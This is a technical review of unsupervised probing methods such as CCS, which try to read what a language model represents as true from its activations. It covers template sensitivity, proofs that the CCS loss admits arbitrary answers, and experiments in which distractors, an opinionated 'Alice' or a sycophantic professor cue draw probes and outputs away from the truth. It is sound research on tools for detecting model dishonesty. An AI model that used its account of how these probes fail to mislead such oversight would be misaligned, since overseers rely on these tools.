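| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 65.4% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5% | 88.2% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

The mean accuracy of CCS is the same to one decimal place with and without the prefix. This is partly luck, because a 3.1-point loss on DeBERTa cancels gains on T5 and UnifiedQA. On DeBERTa, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS more than that of the model's own answers.

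To see what had gone wrong with UnifiedQA's direct answers, Burns and colleagues examined which words the model was most likely to output for IMDb reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" ranked highest. With it, they became less likely relative to irrelevant words, including many numbers, presumably because several of the prefix's absurd answers were numbers. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context and so producing falsehoods. But answering a question about sentiment with a number is a failure to follow the format, which is different from representing a review as positive and calling it negative. Correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, which also suggests a failure to follow the format.

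The result also depends on where in the model the probe reads. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. The figures in the table come from the encoder. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on the decoder's activations, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as it did for the direct answers. They had chosen the encoder because it generally gave a lower CCS loss, which can be measured without labels. So CCS can stay accurate when the output becomes less accurate, at least if the probe reads from an unaffected part of the model.

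### The answer in the middle

A bigger change to the template barely lowered accuracy. For Amazon reviews, Burns and colleagues moved the answer word from the end of the text to an opening sentence about the sentiment of "the following movie review". This could put the only word that differed within a pair far from the last token. The sentence was also inaccurate, since Amazon reviews cover all sorts of products. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, almost the same as with the ordinary templates (about 94%).

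The 94% came from a version of DeBERTa with extra training on whether one sentence implies another, so both the model and the template changed. Still, if the template had a sizeable effect, the change of model would have had to cancel it out.

Sentiment may be too easy a task to reveal the problem. Burns and colleagues suggest that activations differ especially clearly between right and wrong answers on easy tasks like this one. If so, CCS will find that difference with almost any sensible wording, and the template should matter most where the question is hard for the model or a wrong answer is plausible.

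### Three templates for TruthfulQA

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to compare three templates that a researcher might plausibly have chosen. Each example contained a question and a proposed answer, picked at random from the dataset's true and false answers. One text in each contrast pair labelled the proposed answer "True" and the other labelled it "False".

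The default template only adds a request to say whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" template begins with an instruction to "interpret each question literally, and as a question about the real world", to research the answer carefully, to avoid common myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" template presents the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith. Farquhar and colleagues took the instruction from TruthfulQA, where it had improved models' written answers. They left it unchanged to avoid tuning the wording towards the result they expected.

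On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was poor with the default template and better with the other two. The gain was largest for the principal-component method and for k-means, which groups the pairs into two clusters by the difference between their activations. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, they saw no separation between true and false with the default template and some with the others. The literal template helped without mentioning a professor, so the professor character can't explain the improvement.

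The results were less consistent on two smaller models. On T5, with 11 billion parameters, the methods mostly performed at chance whatever the template. On a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the templates differed less systematically, although k-means did clearly better with the professor template. The evidence for a strong template effect on TruthfulQA therefore comes mainly from one model.

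### Was the instruction irrelevant?

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods are sensitive to "irrelevant aspects of a prompt". They argue that an instruction to take the question literally should make no difference to a method that detects truth.

One reply is that the instruction changes the question. Suppose the question is what happens if you break a mirror, and the proposed answer is seven years of bad luck. That answer is right as a report of a superstition but wrong as a prediction. The literal template rules out the first reading, but the default template doesn't, and the human writing that models learn from includes plenty of text in which people give the superstition as the answer. On this view, the two templates express different propositions, and a method that gives different answers to them is working as it should.

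The reply is persuasive for questions like this one, but it doesn't apply to the whole instruction. Telling a model to say "I have no comment" is irrelevant to a text that must end in "True" or "False". Most people would also read the default template as asking about the real world. If a model needs a paragraph of instructions to read the question as people do, a user who left those instructions out would get poor answers and, without labels, couldn't tell.

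The wording might also affect how the model processes the text without changing what the question means. CCS works only if the model evaluates the text while reading it, and an instruction to research each answer carefully might make the model more likely to work out the answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare several instructions that ask for an evaluation in different words with controls that add words without asking for one.

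### Five ways to present a statement

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, but they used labelled probes and did not use TruthfulQA. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their statements ranged from simple facts about cities to counting problems and sums with up to three operations. They presented the statements in five ways.

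| Template | What comes before the statement |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Correctness | "Is the following correct?" |
| True or false | "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" |
| Ability | "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" |
| Ability, for sums | The same, but about the correctness of an arithmetic expression |

The weights of a linear probe, trained separately for each template and each layer, served as the direction for truth. Directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. On the simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for plain statements was almost at right angles to the direction for statements with an instruction, but the directions for the different instructions were closely aligned.

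This suggests that the exact wording of the instruction matters less than whether there is one. Taken literally, the "ability" template is about whether the model is able to judge the statement, so a capable model could answer "Yes" whether or not Paris is in France. Its direction still lined up with the others, which supports the idea that instructions work by getting the model to evaluate the statement. Poulis and colleagues also ran controls to check that extra words in the prompt, or the colon at the end of it, weren't responsible. However, none of their templates includes a warning against myths, so we can't tell from their results how much that warning contributed on TruthfulQA.

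Two probes with a low cosine similarity may still agree, because activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions and two quite different sets of weights can pick out much the same statements. Training a probe with one template and testing it with another is more informative. When Poulis and colleagues moved probes from plain statements to the correctness template, the arithmetic probes got only somewhat worse. The probes for simple facts got much worse at certain layers, and the counting probes did much worse at all layers.

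The instructions also helped probes transfer from sums to facts about cities. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly when both the sums and the facts were plain statements. With any of the instructions, the same probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one about 96% of the time. For a probe trained on sums with one operation, the figure rose from 96% to 100%.

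Adding the word "not" to statements can make a probe fail. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on other statements of that kind, but it ranked statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards. Someone who tested the probe in these layers only on affirmative statements would have missed the problem, which was gone by the middle layers.

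Poulis and colleagues relate these findings to other recent work on rewording. In 2025, Patrick Haller and co-authors corrupted the statements themselves and also found truth probes more fragile than people had assumed. The same year, a study led by Stefan Schouten found that placing a premise before a statement can shift a probe's output for that statement.

### From statements to questions

Other results are more encouraging. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain, labelled factual statements and applied them to questions with proposed answers. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes transferred to both. On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself, which is surprising because the MMLU probes' training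 data matched the test in format and subjects.

They also varied the worked examples placed before each MMLU question. One version had five correct examples, and another had two correct ones followed by three incorrect ones. Performance was nearly identical, so the probes seemed to classify only the final answer. Burns and colleagues likewise found that the truth of the answers in their prefixes made little difference. Adding examples of either kind generally improved performance, though.

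Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's own answers to trivia questions. The probe transferred to this task, raising the share of correct answers from 55.29% among all sampled answers to 64.06% among the 80.26% it accepted. These figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

Rewording seems to affect stronger models less. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any result better than chance as a success, which is a lenient standard.

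| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to follow instructions | 6 of 6 |

These results and those of Poulis and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both teams mostly measured ranking, which ignores the threshold between "true" and "false". A probe's ranking can remain useful in a new format even if its direction is far from the best one for that format. Both teams also had labels, so any instability they found comes from the model's activations and not from a failure to locate the right direction. An unsupervised method is subject to the same instability and can also pick the wrong direction, because a new wording may make some other property more prominent than truth, as happens when a researcher inserts random words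 or someone's opinion.

### Training on many templates

The most obvious remedy, which Burns and colleagues had already built in, is to put every question into several templates and train a single probe on all the pairs. This moves training away from directions that depend on the quirks of one wording.

Using several templates instead of one has brought little benefit in practice. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two approaches and saw no major effect. A single template was slightly worse on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, for two of their three models, but slightly better on IMDb with Chinchilla and on DBpedia with T5. Pooling across datasets as well as templates has had mixed results. When Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all ten datasets, mean accuracy rose by 0.3 points, but the spread across templates also rose, from 3.2 to 3.7 points. On T5 the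 spread doubled from 3.0 to 6.0 points.

Pooling can also do harm. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". For a probe, switching the name is the same as changing one word of the template. The researchers measured how well probes recovered the correct answers to hard questions in Bob's prompts. A score of 0 matches a probe trained on Bob's errors, and a score of 1 matches a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

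CCS scored 0.54 when it trained only on easy questions in Alice's prompts, and 0.15 when it trained on both names and all difficulties together. The principal-component method fell from 0.54 to 0.36. The chance that CCS ranked a random true example above a random false one fell from about 71% to about 58%, where random guessing would give 50%.

The pooled set also contained harder questions, so the name isn't the only difference between the two conditions. The result still makes sense, because pooling helps when the prompts have only truth in common and everything else varies at random. Here the two names changed how the model was about to answer, which gave the probe another strong pattern to find. Adding templates is safer if they differ only in wording, and someone has to judge whether they do.

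### A penalty for disagreeing with a paraphrase

Pooling discourages dependence on wording only indirectly. The non-profit research group EleutherAI added an explicit penalty for it in a method called VINC ("variance, invariance, negative covariance"). EleutherAI reasons that someone who thinks a statement is probably true should think the same of any other statement with the same meaning. It compares paraphrasing a statement to altering a training image in computer vision while keeping the subject recognisable.

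VINC starts from the variance formula behind the principal-component shortcut, where $A$ and $B$ are the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts, and subtracts a term for disagreement among paraphrases. In simplified form, it looks for the direction that maximises

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B) - \beta W$$

Here $W$ is the variance among wordings of the same text, averaged over all the texts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each requirement counts. Suppose that a statement lies at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 along one direction in three templates. The variance is less than 0.01, so the penalty is tiny. If the statement lies at −1, 0.5 and 2 along another direction, the variance is 1.5. VINC will rank the first direction higher unless the second does much better on the other terms. Because the expression is quadratic in the direction, a standard eigenvalue calculation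 finds the best direction, which takes less time than training a CCS probe.

The penalty acts on $e_{i,v}$, the part of the activation specific to one question in one wording. It has no effect on properties that stay the same in every paraphrase, such as whether the statement is true or whether most people believe it. If every template encourages the folk answer to the mirror question, that answer will also stay the same across paraphrases, so the penalty will not affect it.

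### Training the model to agree with itself

A third approach changes the model instead of the probe. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the template. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, with 4 to 15 templates for each of eleven datasets. They measured F1, which reflects both missed and wrongly assigned categories. On average, the F1 scores of the middle half of the templates spanned 13.5 points.

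For each example, their method gets the model's answer with every template. If more than half of the templates produce the same answer, the method uses that answer in place of the missing label. Otherwise it skips the example. Training then makes the majority answer more likely under every template. The method also selects the templates with which the model gave the majority answer most confidently, brings their output probabilities closer together, and moves the probabilities from the remaining templates towards the average of the selected ones.

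To measure agreement, Hejabi and colleagues used the probability that two templates picked at random give the same answer. With $V$ templates, of which $n_c$ choose answer $c$, this is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{V(V-1)} \sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)$$

If eight of ten templates say "Yes" and two say "No", $P_i$, the share of template pairs that agree, is $(56 + 2)/90$, or about 0.64. Over the eleven datasets, training raised agreement by 11.6 points and mean F1 by 8.9, and it reduced the standard deviation across templates by 3.3. An earlier technique, swarm distillation, pulls every template towards the others without first identifying the majority answer. It slightly reduced agreement and raised F1 by only 1.4 points.

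The gains also carried over to wordings the model hadn't trained on. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on five or ten templates and tested on five others, performance and agreement generally improved, and more training templates usually helped. The 2022 comparison of CCS templates did not include this kind of test.

The averages hide an important difference between datasets.

| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
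|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 52.29 | 78.85 | 39.23 | 58.43 |
| StoryCloze | 85.24 | 97.32 | 85.35 | 96.32 |
| RTE | 85.08 | 93.40 | 77.90 | 81.55 |
| CB | 46.73 | 50.26 | 31.70 | 31.81 |
| WSC | 74.29 | 75.23 | 42.39 | 41.68 |
| WiC | 85.00 | 87.01 | 11.45 | 9.99 |

On the first three datasets, the majority answer was usually correct, and agreement and performance rose together. On the last three, agreement rose while performance stayed flat or fell. The most extreme case was WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Answers from different templates agreed 85% of the time before any training, but F1 was only 11. The effect was stronger on a Llama model of similar size, where agreement on WiC rose from 59.48 to 65.07 while F1 fell from 35.36 to 29.80.

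Hejabi and colleagues used labels to discover this. They also used labelled validation examples to choose which version of the trained model to keep, although the training itself used none. Because the method trains the model on its own output, it can't correct a falsehood that the model repeats in most wordings, and would instead teach the model to repeat that falsehood in the rest.

### Choosing a template without labels

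All three remedies reward agreement, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. The formula for $P_i$ uses only the number of votes for each answer, so eight votes for "Yes" and two for "No" give 0.64 whichever answer is correct. The paraphrase penalty in VINC has the same limitation, since it depends on how far apart the wordings lie and not on which side of the probe they fall.

Choosing the template that agrees best with the others only finds the most typical template, which could easily be the wrong one for Chinchilla on TruthfulQA. Someone who wrote nine variations on the default template and one template that asked for a literal reading would find that the literal one agreed least with the others, and might well discard it.

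Another option is to choose the template with the lowest CCS loss, which also needs no labels. Burns and colleagues used the loss this way to choose among training runs and between encoder and decoder. But a low loss only means that the probe divides the pairs cleanly by some property, and a template can make the wrong property easier to find. Farquhar and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide which template best draws out a model's knowledge. If two templates express different questions, there may be no best one, and the user has to decide which question they meant to ask.

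The practical approach is to choose the template using questions with known answers, then apply it to the others. This requires labels, though perhaps only a few, and assumes that the same wording suits both sets. Experiments by Poulis and colleagues give some reason to doubt that assumption. With the template "Is the following correct?", probes trained on sums with one or two operations transferred almost perfectly to facts about cities. But a probe trained with the same template on sums with three operations scored only 0.59 on other sums of the same kind, where guessing would score 0.5.

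## When the probe answers a different question from the one asked

Even with a well-chosen template, the probe may not detect the property the question asks about. Any direction that puts the two members of most contrast pairs on opposite sides can satisfy the CCS objective, and many properties besides truth can produce such a direction. For example, a researcher can ask whether a film review is positive and end up with a probe that detects whether the text contains the word "banana".

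### Any set of answers can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the consistency loss does not favor any one set of yes-or-no answers over another. Burns and colleagues had expected few properties other than truth to satisfy their consistency condition.

Their first theorem starts from a rule $h$ that gives each question 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No". The rule can be arbitrary, such as 1 for every question with an even number of letters. According to the theorem, some probe has a CCS loss of zero and answers every question as $h$ does. To build it, set

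$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

and substitute these values into the two losses:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h(q) - \big(1 - (1 - h(q))\big)\big]^2 = [h(q) - h(q)]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\big(h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\big)^2 = 0$$

The confidence loss is zero because $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two values in the brackets must be 0. The probe's final answer averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which both equal $h(q)$, and this completes the proof. "Are cats mammals?" has fourteen letters, so the letter-counting probe answers "Yes" with complete confidence. It gives the same answer to "Are cats insects?", which also has fourteen. (The sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, but a real probe can get as close as anyone likes.)

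The second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Take any probe $p$, write $f_p(q)$ for its yes-or-no answer to question $q$, and let $g$ be any other list of answers. Wherever $f_p$ and $g$ disagree, replace both of the probe's probabilities by one minus their value. The new probe gives the answers in $g$, and its loss is the same as before. In symbols,

$$p'(x^\pm) = p(x^\pm) \oplus \big[f_p(q) \oplus g(q)\big], \qquad a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a$$

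The bracket is 0 where the two lists agree, which leaves $p$ unchanged, and 1 where they disagree, which turns $p$ into $1-p$.

Suppose a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, but the answer must be "No" to match $g$. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is still 0.01. The original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is low when either probability is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an unintended bias. They prove the theorem for a corrected version, the square of the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, which is 0.01 in both cases.

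Neither theorem shows that CCS will learn such a probe. The proofs treat a probe as a list of probabilities, but a real probe has to compute those probabilities from activations with a single set of weights. A model's activations may not encode the number of letters in a question in a form that a linear probe can use.

On a small training set, though, requiring the probe to be linear rules out very little. With 4,096 numbers in each activation and only a few hundred contrast pairs, some set of weights will usually fit almost any list of answers that includes both "Yes" and "No". Most of these accidental fits would be useless on new questions. Properties that the model itself represents are more easily mistaken for truth, because a probe that finds one will keep detecting it on new questions and will appear to have learned something.

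The probe CCS learns therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. The theorems undermine the argument that the loss alone identifies truth. CCS could still find truth in practice if these other factors happen to lead to it.

### Three facts and eight directions

A small example shows how many consistent directions there can be. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and the model stores three unrelated facts on separate axes. "Cats are mammals" has the activation $(1,0,0)$ and its negation has $(-1,0,0)$. "22 + 59 = 81" and its negation use the second number in the same way, and "Paris is in France" and its negation use the third. For simplicity, the example omits the subtraction of the means.

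Each statement has position 1 or −1 along any direction with weights $(\pm1, \pm1, \pm1)$, and its negation has the opposite position. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the two probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying all the weights by a large enough number makes the probabilities as confident as the loss requires. All $2^3 = 8$ such directions are perfectly consistent. The table lists four, and the other four are the same directions with their signs reversed.

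| Weights | What lies on the positive side |
|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | Cats are mammals; 22 + 59 = 81; Paris is in France |
| $(1, 1, -1)$ | Cats are mammals; 22 + 59 = 81; Paris is not in France |
| $(1, -1, 1)$ | Cats are mammals; 22 + 59 is not 81; Paris is in France |
| $(-1, 1, 1)$ | Cats are not mammals; 22 + 59 = 81; Paris is in France |

Only the first row, or its reverse, separates the true statements from the false ones. Reversing any of the other three rows doesn't make it do so. Prominence can't identify the right direction either, because the activations are equally spread out along all eight directions.

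If the model instead represented all three facts along one shared truth axis, the only remaining solutions would be that axis and its reverse. The number of competing solutions therefore depends on how similarly the model represents different facts, which the loss does not control.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns in practice by adding a word unrelated to the question. Each contrast pair used an IMDb review and a template that ended "the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. After the answer, they added "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. They trained each method 50 times on activations from the middle layers of Chinchilla.

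CCS, the principal-component method and k-means all classified sentiment well without the added words. When the words were added, accuracy on sentiment fell to around 50%, which is chance. The principal-component method and k-means instead identified well which added word the text contained. Results varied across the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number of them identified the word perfectly.

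It is odd that this happens at all. The word is identical in both texts of a pair, so it should cancel when a method compares them, just as the length of the review does. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it can survive. The model may represent a combination of the added word and the answer as a feature of its own. Suppose some direction has the value 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations:

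| Added word | Text with "positive" | Text with "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Shed | −1 | 1 | −2 |

This feature averages zero in each answer column, so subtracting the group means does not change it. Its values for the two members of a pair are always opposite, so it also satisfies the consistency condition perfectly. A probe along this direction labels every "Banana" review "positive" and every "Shed" review "negative".

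Logicians call such a combination an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Truth has the same form in these contrast pairs. The text is true if the review and the answer are both positive or both negative, and false if they differ. A commenter on Sam Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* notes this and suggests that CCS relies on truth being "basic" for the model despite its form. A model that evaluates statements can use information about whether an answer matches a review. It is less clear why it would need to represent whether an answer goes with "Banana", and Marks asks why models represent such combinations.

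The effect varied by dataset and model. Chinchilla showed roughly the same pattern on BoolQ as on IMDb. On DBpedia, the correct answer was more prominent than the added word, and the principal-component method and k-means still found the answer, though some CCS probes found the word. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the added word, but some of its CCS probes also learned it.

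Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, using other random words. On sentiment, CCS averaged 53% accuracy and the principal-component method 51%, while a probe trained with labels reached 94%. The activations still contained information about sentiment that the unsupervised methods failed to find.

### Alice's stated opinion

Many real datasets contain people's opinions, though none would contain "Banana" and "Shed" in this way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom "everyone agrees". After each review they added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. They then added "What do you think? I think it is", followed by "positive" or "negative".

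On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. In a plot of the activations, the examples separated mainly by Alice's opinion, and less strongly by sentiment within each group. The pattern was similar in every layer tested. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the original T5. In the instruction-trained T5, it took several mentions, and even then the CCS probes varied in what they learned.

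The text contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, so the probe may only detect whether the two words are the same. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this explanation is simpler than the idea that the probe reads Alice's beliefs from the model, and that it fits the results equally well. Rewording her opinion, perhaps as "Alice would happily watch it again", would help to separate the two explanations, since neither answer would then repeat a word from her opinion.

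The probe fails to track the review's sentiment under either explanation, but the two explanations have different implications for other methods. If the probe only matches words, a better template might solve the problem. If it finds a representation of someone's beliefs, the problem is harder, because a person's beliefs are consistent in much the same way the truth is.

The prompt also describes Alice as an expert whose answers people always copy, which makes her opinion a good predictor of the next word. A probe that detects her opinion may therefore be tracking what the model is about to output, which CCS was meant to avoid.

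The effect was weaker when Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment. On Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion reduced the average accuracy of CCS on sentiment to 56%, but only a few probes had learned to predict her opinion, and the rest predicted neither her opinion nor the sentiment reliably. On most of the five other models they tested, her opinion often interfered with CCS, though less than on Chinchilla.

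### Alice and the companies

In a third experiment, the text never stated Alice's opinion about the case in question. Farquhar and colleagues used DBpedia texts, each with two possible topics. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice chose a topic. In the control version, she was always right. In the other version, she was right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt explained that she avoids the answer "Company" because she is an anti-capitalist. A new text followed, and the two prompts in the contrast pair ended with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' and 'Alice says "Choice 2"'.

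Half of the new texts were about companies. The researchers chose the probe's orientation using only the other half. Otherwise, they could have made a probe that was wrong about every company look correct by reversing its answers.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on the other topics. The remaining probes were mostly right on both companies and the other topics. The principal-component method and k-means were much less affected and scored well on companies, although a plot of the activations showed clusters for Alice's answer as well as for the correct one.

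Whether those CCS probes made a mistake depends on what the text asserts. Read literally, 'Alice says "Choice 1"' is a claim about Alice. If she always gives the wrong answer for companies, the claim is true when choice 1 is wrong. A probe that predicts Alice's answer evaluates the sentence as written, while one that predicts the real topic answers the question the researchers had in mind. Nothing in the training data specifies which of these they wanted, and which one a probe learned depended on its random starting weights.

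The result hasn't held up on other models. The original T5 did badly with both versions of the prompt, and its probes seem to have learned whether a text was about a company without distinguishing the other topics. The instruction-trained T5 was accurate with both versions. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three more models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate in every condition, and none consistently gave Alice's answer for companies. They suggest that Mistral-7B may be too small to represent her attitude clearly, since Chinchilla has about ten times as many parameters.

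Alice did affect what these smaller models output. When Laurito and colleagues asked the models directly, accuracy on company texts dropped sharply once the examples showed Alice avoiding the right answer:

| Model | Alice always right | Alice wrong about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

This is better evidence for the original purpose of CCS than the absurd prefixes of 2022. The two versions of the prompt have nearly the same format, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the drop, and on Mistral-7B the probes stayed accurate while the model's outputs became less accurate. But the direct answers also got worse on other topics, falling from 98% to 62% for Mistral-7B, so the unusual examples may have confused the model more generally. The outputs were also reasonable predictions of what Alice would say.

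### Political leaning and factual correctness

A distraction that a researcher plants in the text may be more obvious than any in ordinary data. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using two datasets that already contained the competing property.

LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. One template asked the model to judge whether the statement was "politically left-wing", and the other whether it was "factually correct". With the first template, the predictions of all the methods matched the political labels more closely than the factual ones, as they should. With the second, this was still true of every method except ensembles that combined many principal components.

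The probe's answers followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, so users who asked for a fact-check would have received a rough classification of left and right. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to judge whether a politician's claim about last year's budget was accurate, but that alone should have made the answers close to random with respect to both accuracy and political leaning.

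The results were similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly all the methods' answers matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the explicitness labels. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, then relabels them over several rounds using its previous answers as worked examples. This method did no better than the others at fact-checking on LIAR, so it isn't a general solution.

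These failures also affected ordinary prompting and probes trained with labels on an easier task, so they are not specific to CCS. The wording of a question evidently has limited influence on which property these methods pick up, whether they use the model's activations or its output.

### Professors, punctuation and tense

Canavan and colleagues also added distractions of different strengths to the GSM8K mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a problem and two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, followed by the claim that response 1 was more correct than response 2. They then chose one of the solutions at random and favoured or altered it in one of three ways.

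| Added cue | What it consisted of | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | A solution rewritten in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The professor's opinion is harder to explain by word matching than Alice's was. The professor gives a number, while the two texts of the contrast pair end in "True" and "False", so repeating the professor's last word can't produce the right pattern. A method would have to match the number to one of the solutions and connect that solution with the claim, which would still fall short of representing the professor's beliefs.

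Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy does the most damage because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, for instance by how much each cue changes the differences between activations. Without such a measurement, the explanation is limited, because the main evidence that a cue is salient is that the methods' outputs tracked it.

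Unlike punctuation, a professor's view is normally some evidence about whether a sum is right. The professor was right only half the time in this dataset, but a single prompt doesn't show this. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from reasonably treating the professor's view as evidence. This is still a problem for anyone who wants the model's own assessment, since the person quoted in a prompt may be mistaken.

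### How many truth-like features are there?

Burns foresaw that CCS might find a feature that tracks what people would say is true instead of what is true. He argued that a model should have few enough of these truth-like features to list. For example, computing whether Bill Gates would believe each sentence would rarely help a model unless the prompt mentions him.

A researcher could make the list by training one probe, then searching for another that also has a low loss but whose answers are uncorrelated with the first probe's, and so on. Burns guessed that one to three yes-or-no choices would then be enough to pick out the right candidate. Even ten choices, which can distinguish 1,024 candidates, would not worry him much.

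He also proposed a way to choose between the two features without labels. On a question too hard for any person, a feature for human opinion should give a probability of about 50%, while a feature for what the model believes should give a confident answer. This works only if the model's representation of human opinion includes the limits of human knowledge. People are often confident about things they get wrong, so the researcher would have to choose questions on which people have no view.

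Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have many truth-like features. A model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. Extra requirements, such as the right behaviour for "and" and "or", might rule out a feature that distinguishes "Banana" from "Shed", but someone who believes a superstition can still reason about it logically. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal-component method agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Because the two methods start from such different ideas, the researchers suspect that future methods may have similar weaknesses.

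The eight directions in the small example make Burns's task look even harder. If a model stores facts in ten separate groups, such as claims about the climate or claims that divide two political parties, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to assign signs to the groups, which already reaches the number Burns mentioned. A hundred groups would give more than $10^{30}$.

Burns and his critics may be counting different things, however. A model could use only a handful of truth-like features even if its activations contain an enormous number of directions with a low loss. Most of these directions would be arbitrary mixtures that the model never uses, and they might not be prominent enough for CCS to find. The dispute is therefore partly about whether CCS will miss the mixtures because they are less prominent. It could not rule them out this way in the three-fact example, but that example left out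 any common representation of truth.

The experiments give each side some support. Alice's opinion became prominent when the prompt mentioned her, which is the exception Burns allowed. Political leaning was prominent on LIAR even when the prompt asked only about factual correctness, so models clearly represent some things that nobody asked about. But political leaning is a property of the statement, and finding it doesn't show that the model also computes whether left-wing people would believe the statement. None of these experiments tried to list all the candidates, so their number is still conjecture.

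Choosing among $2^k$ candidate directions takes $k$ yes-or-no answers, so ten well-chosen labels could distinguish 1,024 of them. But if the groups are separate, a known answer in one group gives no information about the sign of another. Labels on arithmetic and geography would then leave the sign undetermined for the questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Removing the distraction before training

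These experiments suggest testing a probe by adding a distracting word, such as "Banana", to some prompts and checking whether the probe's output tracks that word. The test needs no labels for the real question, because the researcher knows which prompts contain the word. A probe that tracks the word fails. Passing shows only that the probe found something more prominent than the word, which could be truth or political leaning.

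Laurito and colleagues developed a method, cluster normalisation, for removing distractions that nobody has identified. It changes how CCS subtracts the means:

1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of the two texts. Since one text is true and the other false in every pair, the average should not reveal which is which.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to sort the averages into groups of similar pairs. The algorithm decides how many groups there are.
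3. Within each group, subtract the mean of the "Yes" texts from the "Yes" texts and the mean of the "No" texts from the "No" texts. Rescale each set as well.
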